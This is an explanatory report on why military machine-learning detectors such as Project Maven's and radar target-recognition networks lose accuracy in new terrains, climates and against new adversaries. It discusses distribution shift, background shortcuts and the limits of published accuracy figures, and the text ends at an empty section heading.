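# How Well Military Machine-Learning Models Transfer Between Terrains, Climates and Adversaries

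## What military models are trained to do and what changes between theatres

Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles in drone video, recognise targets in radar images and steer unmanned vehicles across open country. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its task from examples, and those examples always come from particular conditions, such as a certain desert, season, type of camera or enemy with its own equipment. A force may later need the same model in a different theatre, meaning a different combination of terrain, climate, season, population and enemy. Models often perform worse there, sometimes slightly and sometimes so badly that they are unusable. The size of the loss depends on what differs between the two places and on what the model learned from its examples, and a commander can learn little about either from an ordinary test score.

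The best documented military models are object detectors, which take a video frame or a satellite image and return boxes around objects, each with a class name and a confidence score. The main public example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw it, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the algorithm puts boxes on the screen, classifies each object and tracks it, and that a second system places the object on a map. Maven added satellite images in 2020, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project.

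Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the older name for software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. Much of the research on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical three-stage design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. Prescreening discards ground that clearly holds no target, discrimination then separates real targets from clutter (natural features that reflect radar in a similar way), and classification identifies the type of target. SAR images record how surfaces scatter microwaves and look little like photographs, so ordinary computer vision methods do not always work on them.

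Models for self-driving vehicles instead estimate traversability, meaning whether the vehicle can cross a patch of ground and how difficult that would be. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called RACER from 2021 to build such software for off-road driving without GPS or mapped routes, and DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes Army units using the software in exercises. Small attack drones carry related models. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukrainian "last mile" modules that guide a drone to its target after jamming has cut the operator's link.

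Models that predict enemy activity are the least public. The nearest examples Wood and colleagues give are Palantir's MetaConstellation, which alerts a user when incoming data meet conditions the user has set, and Israel's Lavender, which reportedly computes a risk score for each person from phone calls, messaging records, social-media connections and changes of address. Neither forecasts where an enemy unit will go next.

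### From labelled images to a test score

A civilian example shows how a detector is developed. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project that the US Army Research Laboratory funded and took part in, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) worked with ordinary cars. They took aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, from December 2012, in which each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, marked the vehicles by hand, and cut the photographs into squares 14 metres across. The training set had 1,451,144 squares, of which only 19,564 contained a vehicle. Training repeatedly adjusts a detector's internal numbers to reduce the error between its predicted vehicle locations and the marks. Another 188,744 squares formed a validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and 438,189 formed the test set, which is kept out of training so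 that a detector cannot score well by memorising pictures. Detectors go into use after testing. Maven went through the same stages, but its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, also expected to keep optimising each algorithm once it was on a platform.

A detector's test results depend on which errors are counted. Suppose an analyst has marked 50 military vehicles in some desert images, along with 400 other objects that a detector might mistake for them, such as lorries, tents and large rocks. The detector puts a box on 40 of the military vehicles and 20 of the other objects. Its recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its precision, the share of its detections that are real targets, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets, is 20/400, or 5 per cent.

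The false-alarm rate is harder to calculate because it needs a count of non-targets, and a picture of open ground has no natural number of places where a vehicle is absent. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) accordingly describes the "true negative" as losing its relevance in object detection. The example has a count of 400 only because the analyst made a list. Radar engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre instead.

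All these numbers depend on the confidence threshold, the score that a box must reach before the user sees it. At a stricter threshold, the same detector might show 33 boxes, 30 of them right, for a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.60. Average precision covers the whole range of thresholds. It is calculated by ranking the boxes by confidence, plotting precision against recall down the list and taking the area under the curve (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*). Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A box counts as right if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and AP50 requires it to be at least one half. Press accounts of military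 systems tend to give only an "accuracy" figure, which could mean recall, precision or the share of all answers that were right, and these can differ widely for the same detector on the same day.

On any measure, a high score on held-out images is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a place absent from the data, because the held-out images come from the same pool as the training images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and later use all draw on one distribution. The test estimates the detector's average error over the distribution that the images came from. If that distribution includes no jungle, the score would be the same whether the detector was perfect or useless there.

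*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) uses overhead images of California as a stand-in for a military mission. A network trained on images from Southern California to say whether an aircraft was present was right on nearly 98 per cent of held-out images from the same region, but on only nearly 85 per cent from Northern California. Fang and colleagues tested four detectors trained in New Zealand on images of Utah without retraining them, and AP50 lay between 53 and 63 per cent. The same four designs reached 69 to 75 per cent after training on synthetic images of Utah, so part of the shortfall came from the lack of Utah training data rather than from Utah being harder.

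A held-out score can overstate a detector's performance even in the region where it was trained, because neighbouring squares of ground share soil, light and building style. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, cites evidence that this proximity can inflate apparent performance by up to 28 per cent. The standard public collections do not fix the problem. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises DOTA-v2, a widely used set of aerial images, for covering a narrow range of places and times.

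### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Data that match the training conditions are in-distribution, and data from different conditions are out-of-distribution. Let x be a patch of an image and y the right answer for it, say "military vehicle" or "other". The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

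p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of picture is, p(y) is how common each answer is, p(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given picture, and p(x|y) is what pictures with a given answer look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that tracks what students know, sorts shifts by which of these factors changes. The same categories apply to a vehicle detector moved out of the desert.

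In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. If the detector is moved to the jungle, its pictures show green canopy, broken shade and vehicles half under leaves, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. In principle, a model that had learned the right answer for every possible picture would perform as well as before. Real detectors learn p(y|x) only around the pictures they trained on, and some of what they learn is a shortcut, such as relying on the colour of the soil around the vehicle. On pictures unlike those in training, they have to extrapolate. Hodge and colleagues list other causes of covariate shift, including the use at night of a camera model trained on daytime images, and rain or fog beyond what the designers expected.

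In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. This would happen if the detector were moved to a city where the enemy had the same 50 vehicles, but there were ten times as many civilian vehicles and other lookalikes as before, and each kind of object looked the same. The detector would still find the same share of targets and mistake the same share of lookalikes for targets.

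| | Desert | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50 | 50 |
| Non-targets | 400 | 4,000 |
| Military vehicles found | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 20 | 200 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The detector still tells the two apart as well as it did before, but five in six of its detections are now wrong. An operator who knows the new proportions can raise the threshold to reduce false detections without retraining the model, but this lowers recall.

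In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same picture can need a different label. Suppose a detector is trained to label hostile vehicles in a war where the enemy drives T-72 tanks, and it learns that a T-72 is hostile. In the next war a friendly army also has T-72s, as Ukraine's does, and that label is wrong for some of the same pictures. If the developers had chosen the label "tank" instead, there would have been no shift, but someone else would have had to determine whose tank it was. The knowledge-tracing paper calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what the model estimates. It is also the hardest to notice. Unlabelled images from the new theatre can reveal a change in the pictures, but a pure concept shift changes only the correct labels, so only someone who knows those labels can find the errors.

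Real moves between theatres don't fit these categories neatly. Moving to a city changes the class proportions, but walls also hide vehicles, so p(x|y) changes too. Hodge and colleagues count a vehicle type missing from the training data as label shift, but the model has no old p(x|y) for that class, and changing the threshold won't supply one. The split is still useful because a force can use it to work out whether it needs new images, updated class proportions or new labels.

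### Why the early data came from deserts

American developers trained their first detectors largely on images of deserts and dry scrubland because that was where US drones were flying. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book Kraus reviews, told The Wire China that Maven began with the Middle East because US forces were fighting there and their drones were sending back video. She named Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan among the places where the team wanted to work. The objects the 38 initial classes covered were also chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

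The label "desert" hides differences between the video Maven's models were trained on and the first site where they were used. The developers trained the models on thousands of hours of archived Middle East video, but at that site Shanahan found "more scrub brush", fewer buildings, and animals that certain videos had not shown. Government Executive put the site at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Kraus, following Manson, puts the first deployment in Somalia.

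Footage has to be compatible with current systems and labelled before it can train a model, which slowed efforts to broaden the training data. Manson said the Maven team had several years of older video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems. Volunteers from the services labelled images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them. Contractors did better, to varying degrees, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone. There may be no footage to label for a war that has not started. Cody and colleagues point out that collecting it can mean flying in hostile airspace within reach of enemy fire, and that an adversary can change how its vehicles look.

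Training data has become less concentrated since then. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels, and DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that a company now offers that footage, labelled, for training. The footage is a far richer source than anything Maven had in 2017, but it comes from one war. A detector trained mainly on it will learn from images of Ukrainian fields and Russian vehicles, much as older detectors learned from images of Middle Eastern sand and pickup trucks.

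### Model, sensor and hardware

News reports that a system "failed" in the cold or at sea often conflate three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies. The model errs when it receives a usable image but gives the wrong answer, such as missing a tank against snow. The sensor fails when the image is poor. In Manson's example, one drop of ocean spray on the lens of a drone boat's only camera can disrupt tracking. Hodge and colleagues also cite blurred cameras and worn mountings that let the sensor vibrate. The hardware fails when a battery dies or a motor ices up, and the system gives no answer at all.

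Retraining addresses the first of these and may help a little with the second, because degraded images reach the model as a covariate shift and developers can train on them. For the boat, a second lens would help more than retraining, and neither would help with a dead battery. A rough way to tell whether the model or the sensor is at fault is to show the same image to a trained analyst. If the analyst can find the tank, the fault lies with the model. Even this test requires a measure of how well people do the same job, and Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no such baseline.

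## Project Maven's accuracy in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine

Project Maven is the best-documented case of military detectors being used outside the desert, although nearly all the public accuracy figures come from one reporter, Katrina Manson, in her 2026 book, her work for Bloomberg and her interviews. According to Manson, detectors that had become usable over dry ground failed in the Philippines and again in Ukraine, then improved after their makers retrained them on new images. That broad pattern is probably right, but the percentages are harder to interpret because they come from different years and seem to measure different things.

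### What the detectors took in and produced

The first detectors worked on drone video one frame at a time. They could find a lorry in one frame and lose it in the next, so their boxes flickered on and off. Manson, in conversation with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, describes this as very distracting for operators. Maven's staff also had to choose whether to draw a box around a person or cover them with a blob, which could hide a weapon on the shoulder. By 2018, according to Kraus, other Maven models were analysing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps.

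Maven Smart System, now the better-known name, is Palantir's map-based program, which displays these detections beside other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the program from the detectors that feed it. The distinction matters here because the map can be very useful even when the detectors work badly.

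Each detector needed its own labelled pictures. A single "algorithm", the Maven team's word for a trained detector, might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). An expert who tested the early detectors told Manson that there was no store of labelled tank images like those of the traffic lights and cats that people label online, according to Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), which is based on her reporting. Thousands of people then labelled images by hand. The team also had to persuade other units to share their video, including footage from helicopters.

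### Somalia, Afghanistan and the Philippines

The detectors were poor even on the kind of ground they had trained on. In Somalia in 2017, they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the special operators who received the software disconnected it. Maven sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. During a live raid, a detector picked out a person in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong (a precision below 0.5).

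Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a much better figure from the same months, about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into combat trials on video from ScanEagle drones. The two figures may describe different sites or different versions of the software. Because "accuracy" can be measured in different ways, they could also describe the same detector on the same day, if it found 80 per cent of the real objects but made more false detections than correct ones.

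In 2018 Maven expanded to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan. The software there mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but it improved. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran a detector on the same video, it found the shepherd in less than a second.

*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, puts the system's success rate in Afghanistan at 70 per cent but does not say when this was measured, for which objects or by what test. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from the book, gives no percentages, and in her interview with The Wire China Manson describes the detectors only as "good enough" in desert conditions. The 70 per cent figure therefore rests on the reviewer's reading of the book.

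The Philippine figure has better support, because Manson gave it herself. She told The Wire China that the detectors "couldn't recognize anything" there and that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. The background was largely green and the objects were different. The review also gives 30 per cent, and says people now walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A detector can rely on the background as well as the object, which would explain at least part of the fall.

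Manson gives no date for the Philippine trial, but she says detectors "trained in the desert or in the Philippines" later failed in Ukraine. It seems that developers had added Philippine images to the training data by 2022, and that adding images from this second theatre did not prevent the failures in Ukraine.

### Snow and damaged tanks in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was running a targeting cell from Wiesbaden, Germany, where it used Maven to look for Russian positions. In 2021 and 2022 the team narrowed more than 1,500 detectors to about two dozen for Ukraine. Detection scores nevertheless fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, Manson told The Wire China.

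She describes two kinds of failure. The detectors could not recognise tanks and other objects in snow, which is a covariate shift because snow changes the image but not the correct label. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so the corps could not use them to assess battle damage, and an artillery unit might fire shells at a tank that was already destroyed. More pictures of snow would not have fixed this second failure, because the detectors had not learned the distinction the users needed.

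The corps collected new satellite images, including many of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the United States. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson tells Bateman that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services retrained the detectors they had supplied, sometimes overnight. Scores "started to come back up", but she doesn't say by how much. She stresses that the recovery took time, which is a serious drawback for a tool meant to speed up the opening days of a war.

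The corps' reports to Ukraine give a rough idea of the delay. By May, about three months into the invasion, it was frequently sending "points of interest", the locations of possible Russian targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These counts show that the whole system, including human checks and other intelligence, had become useful, but they don't measure how many Russian vehicles the detectors missed. A column of tanks on an open road is also fairly easy to learn from, and there is no public figure for tanks hidden in woods.

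*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 27 square kilometres would produce 270 false detections, more than the number of points the corps sent on its busiest day.

In February 2024, Bloomberg published the only direct comparison between Maven and people. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was "closer to" 60 per cent. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop as low as 30 per cent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the system was looking for a new type of object.

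Later accounts shortened this in different ways. York's (2024) Kyiv Independent article, *NYT*, gives the 30 per cent figure for snow alone. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* omits the figure and reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that success fell elsewhere, which a hurried reader could mistake for a low score in the desert. Bloomberg's own podcast makes clear that scores were worst for snow, cloud and unfamiliar objects, and that much of the imagery had come from the Middle East.

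### Chinese ships

In its later work on Chinese ships, the Maven team tried to gather the right data before a war instead of during one. Early on, when it tried to build a detector for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, then shared the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources including port cameras, boat cameras and infrared systems.

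In the summer of 2025, officials showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a Maven detector could recognise a Chinese destroyer. The demonstration did not establish how often the detector succeeds. Manson told Bateman that the detectors could "sometimes" do it, and she told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, despite the enormous quantity of data.

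Some of the remaining problems had little to do with training images. Developers delivered detectors late and struggled to adapt them to many different drones. Drone makers preferred their own models, which Manson understands were trained on far less data. Spray also interrupts tracking on single-camera drone boats.

Officials also told Manson that the Navy can accept a less accurate detector than the Army can. If civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, nearly everything still there is hostile, so it may be enough for a detector to register that a ship is present. A weapon that misses at sea will probably hit water, whereas in a city it may hit civilians. This is a reasonable argument about how much error a commander can tolerate, but it depends on the civilians having left and on the force knowing where its own vessels are.

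### How much the figures can bear

Put side by side, the published numbers do not form a single series.

| Place or condition | Reported figure | Likely measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 0.5 | Kraus |
| First combat trials, about December 2017 | About 80% | Unclear | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
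| Philippines | 30% or lower | Unclear, perhaps recall | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Unclear, perhaps recall | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, later | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | False alarms by area | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60% | Unclear, perhaps recall | Bloomberg |
| Snow, cloud or a new object, reported in 2024 | As low as 30% | Unclear, perhaps recall | Bloomberg |

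The fall from 70 to 30 per cent could mean different things depending on the measure. If both figures are recall, the detectors went from missing three targets in ten to missing seven, so they had become much worse at recognising targets. If both are precision, label shift alone could explain the fall. With about five and a half times as many lookalikes for each real target, the same detector would go from three wrong boxes for every seven right ones to about 16, which would lower its precision to 30 per cent. Manson's remark that the detectors could not recognise anything and her description of missed tanks in Ukraine both suggest recall, but she does not define the measure.

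The causes are also hard to separate. Both the background and the objects changed between Afghanistan and the Philippines. In Ukraine there was snow, a different army and wrecked equipment, and the new imagery came from satellites, whereas Maven's earliest detectors had worked on drone video. Isolating the effect of the background would require showing the same lorry on sand and against jungle through the same camera, and no such test of Maven is public. The Philippine figure therefore can't be attributed to a green background alone.

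Because of cloud, some of the errors behind the 30 per cent may be failures of the sensor rather than the model. A human score for the same snowy and cloudy pictures would help to separate the two, but the 84 per cent is a general figure for tanks, and it is unclear whether the soldiers and the detectors worked from the same pictures. Manson says the early team had no human baseline, so nobody can say how far the detectors lagged behind people in the Philippines. This is consistent with the 2024 comparison, which came years later and covered one type of object.

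All of this reaches the public through interviews. The government has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years, and Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. The reported failures are probably the more trustworthy part, since people seldom invent a 30 per cent score for a project they worked on. They had the most reason to present the recovery in Ukraine favourably, and that account includes no accuracy figure. The same 30 per cent figure appears for the Philippines, Ukraine and bad weather, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because it could reflect either several separate tests or a round number that people inside the programme remembered and repeated.

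### The case for using an inaccurate detector

Maven's defenders reply that a detector can search areas that no human team could cover, and people can then check what it finds, so comparing it with a soldier on a single picture misses the point. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, similarly says that algorithms can outperform people at identifying objects at scale, though not necessarily in accuracy.

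A poor detector could find more targets than a good team of analysts because it can cover far more video. Before Maven, the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 per cent of its drone video, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If analysts watch 4 per cent of the video and find 84 per cent of the targets in it, they find about 3 per cent of all targets, assuming the targets are spread evenly. A detector that covers all the video would find 30 per cent, even at its jungle score. Real analysts choose the most promising video to watch, so the gap would be smaller, but the detector could still find several times as many targets.

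Human reviewers can correct only false detections, such as a box around a rock, because they aren't shown the tanks that the detector misses. If recall drops sharply in snow or jungle, human review does little to correct it. A commander may then assume that an area with no detections is empty. Human review is a stronger defence of the system where nobody would otherwise examine the imagery than where the detector replaces analysts who would have.

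Checking can also become a formality. Kraus recounts from the book that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps of its targeting process. With Maven, it reduced the number to two, deciding to act and acting, with a person supervising some of the machine's work in between. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the corps matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That is strong evidence of saved labour, but it does not measure how many targets the detectors recognised, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice an error.

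### Accuracy in 2026

No public accuracy figure exists for Maven's current detectors in any theatre. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the detectors have "high accuracy". CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but this covers the whole platform, not just the detectors. Manson still calls military AI a "narrow, faulty tool".

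Officials now publish counts of targets instead. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. An NGA official told Manson that the system had raised capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, then to 5,000 once Maven added large language models. Those models speed up the steps around a strike but do not find objects in images, so the last increase has no bearing on recognition. The campaign's worst known error, a strike on a girls' school that killed more than 150 people, has no bearing on it either. The historian Kevin Baker, quoted in The Verge, blamed a database that people had failed to update and a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

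Even a high accuracy score from Iran would not settle how well Maven transfers to different terrains and climates. Much of Iran is dry, and its terrain is more like the Middle Eastern footage Maven started with than like Luzon or Ukraine in winter.

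## How models come to recognise the background instead of the target

The public record can't show how much of Project Maven's trouble in the Philippines came from the green background, because the objects changed too. Radar researchers can test the background's effect on their own models more directly, by blanking out either the vehicle or the ground around it in each image and measuring what a network still gets right. In the standard test sets, a network can identify most of the vehicles even when they are blanked out, and its reliance on the ground at one site causes errors at another. Even so, hiding the ground recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost when a network is used at a new site.

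### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not the object itself. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Suppose developers train a network on a hundred photographs of a tank parked on gravel and a hundred of a truck parked on a meadow. Gravel predicts the label "tank" exactly as well as the tank's shape does, so learning to respond to gravel reduces the network's training error just as much. Gravel may even be easier to learn, because it fills more of the picture and looks much the same from every side. Given a photograph of a truck on gravel, the network will probably label the truck a tank.

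Testing a model on held-out pictures doesn't expose the problem if those pictures share the training pictures' patterns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It could have told the shapes apart by their outline, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by their position. All three rules worked on both the training and the held-out pictures, so a high score on the held-out ones could not show which rule the network had learned.

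More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts. The developers in the tank example would need pictures of trucks on gravel and tanks on grass. Such pictures can be hard to get for military vehicles, because somebody has to borrow or capture the vehicle, drive it to several kinds of ground and fly a sensor over it on each.

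Wildlife cameras provided an early outdoor demonstration. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to name the animals in pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It was wrong on 19 per cent of other pictures from those cameras and on 41 per cent from nine new sites. The mix of species was similar overall, so label shift is an unlikely cause of the difference. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed about half of the errors in both places, cutting the rates to 8 and 20 per cent, but the network was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new site.

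### Military vehicles on familiar grass

Most of the radar evidence comes from MSTAR, a public set of images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of military vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle at the centre of a 38-metre square of ground. Even the largest vehicles, at about 9.5 metres long and 3.6 metres wide, cover about 2 per cent of the square. The rest of the image shows the vehicle's radar shadow and reflections from the surrounding ground, known as clutter.

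In the standard test, networks are trained on images taken from one downward angle and tested on images taken at similar sites from an angle two degrees shallower. They now score about 99 per cent. But the collectors often recorded all the images of a vehicle type against the same background, so networks can also use the background to identify the type.

The sites were all flat grassland and might look much the same to a person. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, thickness and water content of the vegetation change how it reflects radar. Each vehicle type therefore has a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and the same ratios recur in the test images.

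To find out how much networks use the clutter, Li and colleagues calculated its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the three regions of the image: clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the regions in brackets and noise fills the others. The contribution of the clutter is then

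φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is how much the score rises when the clutter is added, and the weights average these rises over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight networks, the clutter supplied between 27 and 50 per cent of the total score. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also relied most on clutter, which supplied 50 per cent of its score, compared with 27 per cent from the vehicle. In a smaller network, the clutter's share rose early in training, which suggests that clutter was the quicker cue to learn.

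To test what happens when this cue changes, Peng and colleagues cut each vehicle and its shadow out of the test images and pasted them onto other real ground recorded by the same radar. Six networks that had scored between 96 and 98 per cent lost between 48 and 73 percentage points. Making the original ground brighter or darker by 3 decibels, roughly a factor of 1.4, lowered scores by 24 to 73 points. Since water in vegetation affects its brightness, a wet season might cause some of the same loss even in the same place. The images were edited, though, so part of the loss may come from an unnatural edge around the pasted vehicle.

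### Recognising vehicles that are not in the picture

MSTAR is old and small, so newer data might not share its defects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at China's National University of Defense Technology, released a larger dataset, *ATRNet-STAR*, which they describe as a replacement for MSTAR. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and lorries, in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil.

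Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran the same controls on both sets. Shaya made "background only" images by setting the pixels in a square around the vehicle to zero, and "vehicle only" images by setting everything outside the square to zero. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya trained separate networks on each kind of image, three times each, and tested them on images masked the same way. Another control used only the square's position, in case where a vehicle sat in the image revealed its type.

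| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Position of the square only | Not needed, vehicles centred | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR experiment, the blank square that hid the vehicle left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly almost three times in four.

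These numbers measure how much information the background contains, but the Shapley values and background swaps are also needed to show whether a network relies on it when the vehicle is visible. Part of the 63.3 per cent may come from the vehicles' shadows. At the shallowest viewing angle, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow more than 5 metres long, and its end can extend beyond the blank square. Networks may also have learned individual parking places instead of types of ground. Liu and colleagues seldom moved the vehicles because of the time and cost, and they divided the images at random between training and test. A network could therefore train on a patch of ground and be tested on the same patch, seen from a slightly different direction.

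### What happens in a new scene

ATRNet-STAR's official scene change is the closest test to a change of theatre. Networks train on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on the three cluttered ones. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear on bare soil in the training data, so a network that recognises bare soil can rule out the other 29 without using any information from the vehicle itself. Shaya repeated the masking on this split.

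| What the network saw | Training scenes | Factory | Urban | Woodland | All new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% | 30.8% |

The background-only network scored 75.6 per cent in the training scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones, so almost all of what it had learned applied only to the training scenes. Including the background also lowered accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points compared with giving networks only the vehicle, although it raised accuracy slightly in the training scenes.

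But the whole-image network had lost 74 points, and hiding the ground recovered only 8 of them. That probably understates the effect of the ground, because the median vehicle's box fills only about a third of the "vehicle only" square, and most of the rest is the surrounding surface.

Changes to the vehicle's own image must account for much of the remainder. Liu and colleagues describe two ways a cluttered scene causes these changes. A building or roadside tree can put the vehicle in radar shadow, which weakens or removes its reflections. Trees also cause layover. Radar places each reflection by its distance, and the top of a tree is closer to an airborne radar than its base, so the tree's image leans towards the radar and can fall across a vehicle in front of it. Hiding the ground helped least in woodland, by 4 points, as expected if trees had altered the vehicle's image.

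The exact scores depend heavily on how the network is trained. Liu and colleagues tested a network of the same family on the same split, and it scored 16.5 per cent overall and 4.2 per cent in woodland, where Shaya's scored 20 per cent. The ten networks Liu's team tested ranged from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent overall. All of them did badly, but a difference of a few points between networks in different studies means little.

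Pretraining on radar images did not help either. SARATR-X is a foundation model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images, whereas Shaya's main network was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two were practically equal on whole images from familiar scenes, but SARATR-X was more accurate when the vehicle was removed, at 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent on whole images and 26.1 per cent on the vehicle alone.

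Shaya suggests that filling in missing patches teaches a network to model terrain very well, since most of a radar image is terrain. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison covers only one foundation model and one way of fine-tuning it. In the official benchmark, the two kinds of network also rank in the opposite order on new scenes. The safer conclusion is that pretraining on radar images did not stop the network from relying on the background, and that a normal test score did not reveal the difference.

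### A change in viewing angle

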